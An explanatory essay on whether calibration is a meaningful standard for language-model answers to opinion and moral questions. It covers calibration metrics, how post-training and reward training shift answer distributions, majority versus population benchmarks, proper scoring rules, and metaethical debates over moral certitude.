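# Is calibration a meaningful standard for language model answers to opinion questions?

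## What is calibration, and how is it measured in language models?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives to events and how often those events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated over those days if it rains on about seventy of them. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models work by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a text.

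Most of that research concerns questions with a right answer, such as quiz questions and school mathematics. Language models also answer questions about morals, politics or taste, and some researchers call those answers miscalibrated too. The word's meaning is much less clear there, because these questions have no agreed answer to check the model's answers against.

### From rain forecasts to a formula

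According to an explanation quoted in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, Britain's Met Office uses "an 80% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean that it will rain where you are on about 80% of days with conditions like tomorrow's. It doesn't mean rain over 80% of the region or for 80% of the day. A single dry day therefore doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, and checking a forecaster's probabilities requires a record of many forecasts. Hallenbeck published such a check in 1920, in a table that sorts 123 forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and gives the percentage of times that rain followed in each group.

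A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a place where it rains exactly every other day. A forecaster there who ignores all the evidence and always announces 50% is calibrated overall, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. Clustering probabilities near 0 and 1 is therefore a fault only when the events don't occur at about the predicted rates.

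For a system that answers questions, the event of interest is usually that its answer is correct. Perfect calibration then requires, for every value of p between 0 and 1:

Pr(correct given confidence p) = p

If a system is calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7 should be correct, and 90% of those to which it assigns 0.9. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the same condition in slightly different notation.

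The formula covers only the answer to which the system gives the highest probability. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) also describes a stricter version that covers every option. Suppose a system gives three options the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 on each question in a batch. The first option should be correct in 90% of the batch, the second in 7% and the third in 3%. The weaker version is more popular because testing the stricter one requires many questions with the same set of probabilities, and these are hard to find.

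### Expected calibration error

Even the weaker version needs some approximation, because a system seldom attaches exactly the same confidence to many answers. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten bins of equal width, so that all confidences between 0.7 and 0.8 go together. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

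ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is a made-up test of 100 questions in which the answers fall into only three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
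| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.07, so confidence and accuracy differ by seven percentage points on average. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the system is overconfident. ECE does not show the direction of the error because it ignores the sign of each gap. A reliability diagram shows the direction by plotting the share correct in each bin against the average confidence. An overconfident system produces points below the diagonal.

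ECE has known weaknesses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that it depends on how researchers draw the bins, and that a system can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the made-up test, 74 of the 100 answers are correct. A system that gave the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.74, would have an ECE of exactly zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

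For this reason many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. If every answer in the table is assigned its bin's average confidence, the original system scores about 0.175 and the one that always gives 0.74 scores about 0.192. The Brier score ranks the two systems in the opposite order from ECE because it reflects how informative the probabilities are as well as how well calibrated they are.

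### What the definition needs

Measuring calibration requires a probability assigned to an event and an outcome that a third party can check. A forecaster gives a probability of rain, and anyone can later check whether it rained. On a quiz, a system gives its confidence in an answer, which can be checked against the answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most current benchmarks already provide both the probability and the outcome, but that neither is simple to define for open-ended writing. Hu and colleagues introduce their marker for correctness only for tasks that have an automatic checker or some other oracle.

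Baan and colleagues point out that the usual definition of calibration implicitly assumes every prediction is either right or wrong. They argue that this assumption fails where people disagree about the right label.

Calibration also requires a forecast, and not every probability is one. A loaded die may land on six half the time, but that frequency becomes a forecast only when someone uses it to predict the next throw. Language models constantly produce probabilities as part of how they work, so one has to ask what event a particular probability is about.

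### Base models, post-training and opinion items

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A base model is trained only on this task. Developers show it enormous quantities of existing text and adjust it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. A base model given a question may continue the text with an answer or with more questions.

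Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the base model's objective of predicting text but uses example replies written in the style of a helpful assistant. Later stages replace that objective with one based on rewards or preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, developers adjust the model to produce replies that score well on a measure of what people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim, but trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

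An opinion item is a question, usually multiple choice, that asks for a view or a value judgment and has no agreed correct answer. Researchers mostly take these items from large surveys of people, such as Pew Research Center polls in the United States and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. Some researchers want to know whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Others hope to use models as stand-ins for respondents, for example to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. A single answer is of little use for either purpose, so researchers want the model's answer distribution, which is the probability that it gives each possible answer.

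### Three ways of reading an answer distribution

The most direct method is to read the next-token probabilities. The researcher presents the item with lettered options, stops where the answer should begin, looks up the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on, and rescales them to add up to one. This takes a single pass through the model. The method is harder to use when answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which studies choices among 300 airports identified by three-letter codes, gives a figure of 300 to 900 passes for each distribution. Another limitation is that many commercial providers disclose only the few most probable tokens.

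Repeated sampling avoids both obstacles. The researcher asks the same question many times, sampling each answer from the model's probabilities, and counts how often each answer appears. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each factual question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

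The two methods should give nearly the same results for a one-letter answer, since sampling estimates the probabilities that the first method reads directly. They can still differ if the model does not begin its reply with the letter. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared the two on items from the World Values Survey and found that first-token probabilities closely tracked the results of repeated generation.

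The remaining method is to ask the model to state numbers, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. On a factual question, the numbers normally express confidence that an answer is correct. On an opinion item, researchers usually ask how some group of people divides, and the reply is a reported split. A reported split is an estimate about other people, not a measure of how likely the model is to give each answer, and the model may respond quite differently when asked to answer the item itself.

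Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much the methods can differ. They told a model the coin's probability of heads and instructed it to simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities for heads and tails differed substantially from the probability in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out a sequence of 30 flips in one reply or stated the probabilities. Missing information cannot explain the failure, because the prompt gave the model the exact distribution.

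Opinion questions show a similar gap. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country's population would. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest next-token probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage. The next-token probabilities were also far more concentrated than real respondents' answers, while the stated percentages were slightly flatter. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found a similar difference when Llama-3.3-70B chose travel destinations. Repeated sampling produced very few airports, while the stated percentages were spread widely, and making the sampling more random hardly reduced the difference. A judgment about "the model's distribution" therefore means little unless it specifies which method produced the distribution.

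### The finding on factual questions

The comparison between base and post-trained models became widely discussed with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which included calibration curves for multiple-choice questions with known answers. The base model was well calibrated, meaning its probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The post-trained model was noticeably less well calibrated.

Later studies have mostly found similar results. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from several families on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. The study also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. A 2026 study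 of six pairs of models found the same pattern in every pair. In one pair, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a base model should be calibrated even though nobody trains it to be. Suppose that when a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is correct only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from its top answer in those cases. Training for prediction tends to find such simple improvements, so it should remove the mismatch. This argument applies only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed. A model that must first reason through a long calculation can't do this, and in the experiments base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The argument also doesn't cover training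 on rewards, so it gives no reason to expect calibration in a model rewarded for preferred replies, though it doesn't imply that such rewards must spoil calibration.

Studies disagree about whether post-training worsens calibration. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models often remain better calibrated than their post-trained versions, and uses the base model as a reference for correcting the post-trained one. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE after post-training in the Qwen3 family, across model sizes and with three methods of estimating confidence. Others have found the reverse in models from the same family, so the result probably depends on the questions and on how researchers estimate confidence.

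As of late 2026, the prevailing view is still the one from 2023. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but instruction tuning and RLHF then damage their calibration even as accuracy improves. Developers have done little to update this view. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hu and colleagues surveyed a longer list of major releases since GPT-4 and also found none.

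Hu and colleagues also apply the idea of calibration to opinions. They count it as a form of miscalibration when a model answers contested survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation. They compare confidence with correctness for factual claims, but for these questions they compare the model's distribution with "a reference distribution", which someone must first choose and estimate.

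### An invented example

An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Researchers ask a group of people, a base model and the post-trained model made from it, "Is it wrong to eat meat?", with "yes" and "no" as the only options. The figures for the two models are next-token probabilities, and repeated sampling gives the same result.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 30% | 70% |
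| Base model | 40% | 60% |
| Post-trained model | 3% | 97% |

For a factual question, we could collect many answers like those behind the 60% and the 97%, use an answer key to count how many are correct, and compute the gap between that share and the models' percentages. Here we have a percentage for each model and one for the people, but no answer key. Neither model has been asked how the people's opinions are split or how sure it is of anything, so it is unclear which of the two is miscalibrated.

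## Can the answers people give take the place of correct answers?

The meat question has no answer key, but the researchers in the example do know how people answered it. They can judge the model against those answers in two ways. The majority standard treats the most common human answer as correct and then measures calibration in the ordinary way. The population standard compares the model's answer distribution with that of a named group of people, without treating any answer as correct. Narrowing can be good by one standard and bad by the other.

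### Scoring against the most common answer

Researchers who train classifiers often collect labels from several people for each example and settle disagreements by majority vote. Baan and colleagues show why the majority label is a poor answer key when people genuinely disagree. A classifier that reproduced the human votes exactly would give a label 60% whenever 60% of people chose it. Its top label would always be the majority label, so its accuracy would be 100%. But its confidence would equal the size of the majority, which is below 100% on every item where people disagree. The classifier would therefore be miscalibrated, and the error would grow as the majorities shrank. It could remove the error only by putting full confidence in the majority label, and it would then no longer represent the disagreement.

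Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the second is "The woman is sewing." For this pair, 35 people chose "correct", 34 "incorrect" and 31 "neither". Predictions that exactly matched the human votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model the researchers trained to choose among the three labels, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it picked the majority label for only 74% of the pairs.

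The size of this effect partly reflects the data, since ChaosNLI deliberately selected pairs on which earlier annotators had been closely divided. The pairs also concern the meaning of sentences rather than values. But the argument applies to any set of items on which people disagree.

It applies to the meat example too. Suppose a survey has many items on which 30% of people say "yes" and 70% say "no", and the two models answer all of them as they answer the meat question. "No" is always the majority answer, so a model whose top answer is "no" is 100% accurate. The post-trained model gives "no" a probability of 97%, so its error is 0.03. The base model gives it 60%, for an error of 0.40, and a model that matched the people exactly would give it 70%, for an error of 0.30. Under the majority standard, post-training has nearly eliminated the base model's miscalibration, and the best possible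 model would say "no" with complete certainty.

Developers use majority labels to adjust models as well as to measure them. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Two clusters had clear labels, while annotators split 70/30 over the third. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Fitting that number to the majority labels gave 0.62, and dividing by a number below one makes the classifier more confident. The error against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against the label of a randomly chosen annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

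On ChaosNLI, fitting corrections to the annotators' actual labels helped far more than making the corrections more flexible. Tao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a method that adjusts every label's score separately, fitting both to majority labels. The more flexible method did slightly worse when tested against randomly chosen annotators. With RoBERTa, fitting to the annotators' actual labels reduced the calibration error from 10.6% under ordinary temperature scaling to 3.2%. One randomly chosen annotation per item was enough to get most of this benefit.

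### Scoring against a group's answers

Tao and colleagues use a measure that keeps the formula for calibration but applies it to whether a person drawn at random from the annotators would give an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. People do give each answer with some frequency, which anyone with the votes can check. A model that gives "no" a probability of 70% is then calibrated if, across the items where it does so, 70% of randomly drawn people say "no".

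Researchers who work with surveys have adopted much the same idea. *Speak vs. Know*, for example, rests on the premise that a model should be judged on an opinion question by whether its distribution of answers matches a target group's. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as a chosen reference population is. They also call such a model "well-calibrated" to that population, applying a term from forecasting to opinions.

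There are several ways to measure the match. Baan and colleagues propose three, all of which compare the model with people item by item:

- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
- The entropy difference compares how evenly the model and the people divide among the answers. It is negative if the model is more concentrated than they are.
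- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order of popularity as people do.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a measure called the collision ratio. A collision occurs when two independently drawn answers are the same. In the meat example, two random people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while two answers from the post-trained model agree with probability 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the people's, which is 1.62 here. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. Skobelev and colleagues call a ratio of exactly 1 "calibrated diversity".

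| Meat example | Base model | Exact match to people | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Error under the majority standard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Entropy difference (bits) | +0.09 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Same ranking as people | yes | yes | yes |
| Collision ratio | 0.90 | 1 | 1.62 |

By total variation distance, the base model now matches people's answers better than the post-trained model does. The ranking score doesn't change, because "no" comes first in every column. Entropy and the collision ratio measure only how varied the answers are. A model that reversed the people's split and gave "yes" 70% would have a perfect collision ratio of 1, even though its total variation distance would be 0.40.

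### Can training produce the match?

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to vary its answers by the right amount. They fine-tuned four small post-trained models on individual answers from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer to one item. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

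After roughly 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. But on the General Social Survey, a small amount of fine-tuning first raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio from 0.99 to 2.22, and more data then brought it back down.

A median ratio of 1 does not show that the models had learned the right shares, as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen3.5-2B had a ratio near 1 before fine-tuning, yet none of the four models started with a median total variation distance below 0.318 on any survey. The fall in this distance is better evidence that they learned the shares. It started between 0.318 and 0.763 and ended between 0.057 and 0.109 after training on all the data. The final distances were larger, between 0.187 and 0.282, against respondents whose answers had not been used to train the models or monitor the training. Some of these comparisons rested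 on as few as five people's answers, so chance alone would produce a sizeable distance.

Even a large survey gives only an estimate of a group's opinions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) calculates that if a population splits 60/40, a random sample of 100 people will typically misstate each share by about 4.9 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many people. A difference of a few points between a model's answers and a survey's results may therefore be only sampling error.

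The same paper expresses a model's error as a number of respondents. It counts a model as worth r respondents if its squared error equals that expected from a random sample of r people. On this scale, the base model in the meat example is worth 21 respondents and the post-trained model about three.

### Calibrated overall but wrong on every item

Matching a group's shares is a stricter requirement than calibration, because a model that matches them on every item is automatically calibrated, but a calibrated model may not match them on any. Suppose people split 90/10 on one item and 50/50 on another, and a model forecasts 70/30 on both. If equal numbers of people answer the two items, the first answer turns up 70% of the time overall, so the model is calibrated when the items are pooled. But on each item, the total variation distance between its forecast and the group's shares is 0.20.

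Baan and colleagues give this as a reason to score items one at a time, and their results show how much pooling can hide. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE against the majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very bad mismatches, but also the number of items on which the model matched people almost perfectly.

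The gap remains when researchers score models against randomly drawn annotators instead of the majority. Tao and colleagues found a pooled error of about 11% for classifiers with ordinary temperature scaling on ChaosNLI. When they measured the error on each item separately, it averaged between 19% and 25%, depending on how divided the annotators were. The pooled figure is lower because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The per-item error is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what people think about a particular question.

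### Scoring rules that favour narrowing

A survey records one answer per person, so it's natural to score or train a model on individual answers. Whether this rewards the model for matching the spread of people's answers depends on the scoring rule. The simplest loss is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If 70% of people say "no", a model that forecasts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that gives "no" a probability of 100% has a lower average loss of 0.30, because it loses nothing on 70% of people and a full point on the rest.

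The table below compares this loss with the Brier score and the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast for "no" and "yes" | One minus probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 (base model) | 0.460 | 0.220 | 0.632 |
| 70/30 (exact match) | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 97/3 (post-trained model) | 0.312 | 0.283 | 1.073 |
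| 100/0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | infinite |

In the first column, the simple loss falls steadily as the forecast narrows. The Brier and log scores are both lowest for the honest forecast. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true distribution gives the best expected score. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, but the simple loss isn't.

Baan and colleagues describe total variation distance as a proper scoring rule, and when it compares a forecast with a group's full shares, only an exact match brings it to zero. But the total variation distance between a forecast and one person's answer is exactly one minus the probability given to that answer, which is the loss in the first column. Researchers can avoid that loss by combining the answers into shares before they measure the distance. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying,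 does this and reports all three measures against the annotators' shares.

The choice of rule also helps explain the results of fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises the log score, so with enough individual answers the model should approach the group's true split. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the model's collision probability and the group's can't exceed the square root of the model's excess log score, which is how much worse its expected score is than a perfect forecast's. As the excess shrinks to zero, the variety of the model's answers must therefore approach the variety of the group's.

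Reinforcement learning can instead move a model's answers away from the distribution of people's answers. A common approach gives the model a reward of 1 when its answer matches a particular respondent's and 0 when it doesn't. The expected reward is the average probability the model gives to people's actual answers, so the model maximises it by always choosing the most common answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, compared this reward with a version that adds a bonus for answers the model has given less often than a demographic group does, and a penalty for answers it has given too often. They trained Qwen3-4B on items from Pew surveys and measured how closely its answers fit the group's by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, on which 0 is a perfect match.

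The matching reward alone reduced the divergence from the untrained model's 0.169 to 0.104. With the added term, the divergence was 0.068, and the model still matched individual respondents about 52% of the time. On questions absent from training, the added term made a smaller difference, lowering the divergence from 0.103 to 0.088. Training directly on the shares brought the model much closer to people's answers than the matching reward did, with a divergence of 0.0075.

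A model that always gives the most common answer is not necessarily making a mistake. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that anyone trying to maximise accuracy should put all the probability on the most likely outcome. In the meat example, a model that always says "no" agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while one that samples from the 70/30 split agrees only 58% of the time. Predicting one person's answer is a different task from reproducing how a group divides, and a model that does one as well as possible will do the other badly.

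### What matching shares can conceal

A model can match the overall split of opinion in a population and still misrepresent every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical population with two equal groups. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the overall 50/50 split right, with a total variation distance of zero, but is off by 0.60 on each group.

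Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this. They included a baseline that ignores demographic information and gives every respondent the same shares for a given question. On familiar questions, its average divergence from the demographic groups was 0.0071, the lowest in the comparison. They also measured how well each method captured groups' differences from the overall result, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect. The baseline necessarily scored about zero. The model trained directly on shares scored 0.077, while the model with no training on the survey scored 0.218. The trained model's excellent fit therefore came mostly from learning what respondents in general say.

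A model can also get the links between answers wrong. Suppose 30% of people think eating meat and wearing leather are both wrong, and everyone else thinks neither is. If a model answered each question independently with the right probabilities, only 9% of its simulated respondents would object to both, and 21% would object to leather but not to meat. Comparing the shares one question at a time would not detect this error.

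Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for errors of this kind on 193 World Values Survey questions. They compared two ways of making a small model answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was to use OpinionGPT, whose developers had fine-tuned a separate version of the model on Reddit posts by members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer than prompting to the real shares of people giving each answer for eight of the ten groups.

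Williams and colleagues then calculated how strongly the average answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the groups, and compared the pattern with the human one. OpinionGPT's pattern had a correlation of 0.090 with the human pattern, worse than the 0.158 for the prompts. Both methods did badly, since two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999. The study used one small model and group averages rather than individuals' complete sets of answers, and larger models may do better. Even so, it shows that a method can better match the share of people who give each answer without better matching how answers to different questions are related.

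Researchers can address these problems by taking more measurements while keeping the population standard. They can compare subgroups as well as totals, and correlations as well as shares. But finer comparisons need more data, because a survey with thousands of respondents may include very few people of a given age, sex and religion.

### Whose answers, and why match them?

More data can't settle which population to use. Suppose that in a second group, 95% of people say that eating meat isn't wrong. The post-trained model's total variation distance from this group is 0.02 and the base model's is 0.35, so the verdict flips again although neither model has changed. Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask who the target population should be for a general model like ChatGPT. Real populations can also differ too much for a single set of answers to be close to both. On the international survey questions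 that Sorensen and colleagues used, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26.

Baan and colleagues likewise accept that no single population's judgements are universally correct, and that even one set of annotators may mix groups with different views. Wu and Bodhwani respond by treating the choice of people, like the choice of measure, as a separate part of any claim about a match. This seems right, and it applies to more than opinions, since nobody can check a forecast of rain without knowing which place it is for.

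For many uses, the purpose determines whose answers the model should match. Someone who wants to try out a questionnaire before running it in Germany needs answers like those Germans would give. The prompts in the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues specify whom the model should imitate, so it is fair to score its answers against those people's answers. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat hasn't specified a population. A researcher can still compare the reply with a national survey, but nothing in the question makes that nation the right comparison.

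Wagner and Abend question whether a chatbot should answer as a population does. If 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that matches them will confidently tell one user in ten the same. Wagner and Abend anticipate the objection that the population standard shouldn't apply to a factual question with a known answer. They argue that even when every opinion is legitimate, each user receives only one, stated as though it were the model's settled view. A user in a single conversation can't see the variety that exists across thousands of them. They would prefer a single reply that describes how people's opinions divide.

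Sorensen and colleagues concede part of this. They note that a model which matches a population will voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest that developers could limit the model to a range of reasonable answers. They don't recommend matching where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Their case for matching rests on tasks such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, where the researcher wants varied answers. The objection about single conversations has little force there, because the researcher sees all the answers together, but it has much more force against using a match with the public as a general standard for assistants.

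Wagner and Abend's other criticism is that Baan and colleagues confuse the proportion of annotators who choose a label with the probability that the label is correct. The two can differ. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats vote shares as forecasts, so among questions on which 60% of annotators choose an option, that option should be correct 60% of the time. In the paper's worked example, with 40 questions and 100 annotators for each, the votes fail this test on one group of questions. The test requires an answer key that doesn't come from the votes.

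Baan and colleagues have a reasonable defence, since their definition covers only the probability that a person will choose a label, not whether the label is correct. Opinion items have no separate answer key, so this is the only reading of the shares that anyone can check. If a model gives "no" a 70% probability when asked whether eating meat is wrong, and 70% of people answer "no", the model has predicted people's answers accurately. But the match is no evidence that 70% is the right confidence to have in that answer.

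## Can an opinion be well or badly calibrated if no answer is true?

The truth about whether eating meat is wrong might show how confident anyone should be that it is, though other people's answers can't. Calibration would then work as it does on a quiz, except that it would compare a person's credences, meaning degrees of belief from 0 to 1, with moral truths. This makes sense only if moral claims can be true, which philosophers dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

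### Unknown answers and absent ones

Some questions have answers that nobody has recorded yet. For example, a hospital may hold thousands of scans that no specialist has read, and each one either shows a tumour or doesn't. Other questions have answers that nobody will ever find out, such as whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. Some questions may have no true answer, and a plausible example is whether sardines are tasty.

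If no answer about sardines is true, "correct" has no meaning in the formula for calibration, and a confidence of 90% is neither too high nor too low. This differs from cases where a true answer exists, even if nobody can check it. A program that reads scans may be overconfident, and a specialist can prove it by labelling the scans. Someone who made a thousand guesses like the one about Caesar's hair, each with 90% confidence, would almost certainly be overconfident, although nobody could count the misses.

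*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labels but still assumes there is a truth. It corrects an overconfident model by comparing it with a weaker one that is taken to be calibrated. In the paper's example, two forecasters estimate the chance that various investments will double in value. One always says 50% and is calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The other says 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the rest, which averages 40%, so the second forecaster can't also be calibrated. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction raises both figures by ten points, to 20% and 80%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%.

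Kong and colleagues use a base language model as the calibrated reference to correct its post-trained version. This reduced expected calibration error by more than 40% on multiple-choice benchmarks.

The same calculation would produce new probabilities for moral questions, since it needs only the two models' probabilities. But the guarantee of improvement holds only if each question has a true answer and the base model is calibrated to those answers. Researchers have tested base models' calibration on quizzes with answer keys. Nobody can test calibration to moral truths this way, and if there are no moral truths, the base model can't be calibrated to them.

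### A credence that nobody can score

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, "eating meat is wrong" has an answer even if no one can prove it, as does the claim about Caesar's hair. Someone who gives a credence of 0.9 to each of a hundred moral claims, only 60 of which are true, is overconfident. A language model could be overconfident in the same way if its probabilities express credences, but whether they do is a separate question.

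In the meat example, a realist can say that either the base model's 60% or the post-trained model's 97% might belong to a well-calibrated set of credences, but there is no neutral way to check. Anyone who writes an answer key has to use their own moral judgment, so the score measures how far the model agrees with that person.

Logic can reveal some calibration errors even when we don't know which answers are true. Suppose a person gives a credence of 0.7 to each of a hundred moral claims and also to the denial of each. If every claim is either true or false, exactly half of the 200 statements are true, so the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But passing this test proves very little, since someone with no moral insight can pass it by giving every statement 0.5.

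### Can an attitude be 70% certain?

Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a desire, instead of describing a fact. In A. J. Ayer's early version, moral statements are neither true nor false, so calibration can't apply to them. Most expressivists today want to preserve more of ordinary moral talk, including differences in how sure people are of their moral judgments. In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) writes that he is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible.

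Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, an article first published in 2002, argues that expressivists can't easily explain this. As Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out the argument, moral judgments vary in three ways:

- Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment.
- Importance is how much value or weight the judgment gives to something.
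- Robustness is how stable the person's confidence is when new information comes in.

The certitude, importance and robustness of a moral judgment can vary separately. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, describe someone who has little confidence that an autonomous life is of great value but is nearly sure that bodily pleasure is of moderate value. They also describe a person who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads, so she has high certitude at any given moment but little robustness. A desire, however, seems to vary only in its strength and its stability over time. If strength represents importance and stability represents robustness, nothing is left to represent certitude.

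One possible solution is to add a second layer of desire. How much I want to keep my promises would represent importance, and how much I want to have that desire would represent certainty. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a demon might threaten to harm my family unless I desire to keep my promises. I would then strongly want to have that desire, but I wouldn't be any more certain that I have reason to keep my promises.

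Lenman's own solution is that wondering whether abortion is wrong means wondering what attitude an improved version of yourself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would take to it. Certitude is your confidence about what this improved self would want you to do, and importance is how strongly they would want it. On this account, a credence can be right or wrong about the improved self's attitude, although nobody can consult that self to check.

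But a person can be sure what a clever, fully informed version of themselves would want and still doubt that it is right. MacAskill and colleagues argue that Lenman's account leaves out this doubt because it covers only factual uncertainty. In his earlier theory, Ridge tried to include the doubt by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow an ideal adviser, relative to their other desires.

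Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude*, raised objections to this theory that Ridge now regards as serious. A credence can't exceed 1, but desires have no maximum strength, so it is unclear what would count as complete certainty. The theory also makes moral confidence depend on irrelevant desires. Suppose a woman's desire to follow her adviser has a strength of 6 and her other desires add up to 4, so its relative strength is 0.6. If she then falls in love and her other desires add up to 14, the relative strength drops to 0.3, and the theory implies that she has become less confident in all her moral judgments.

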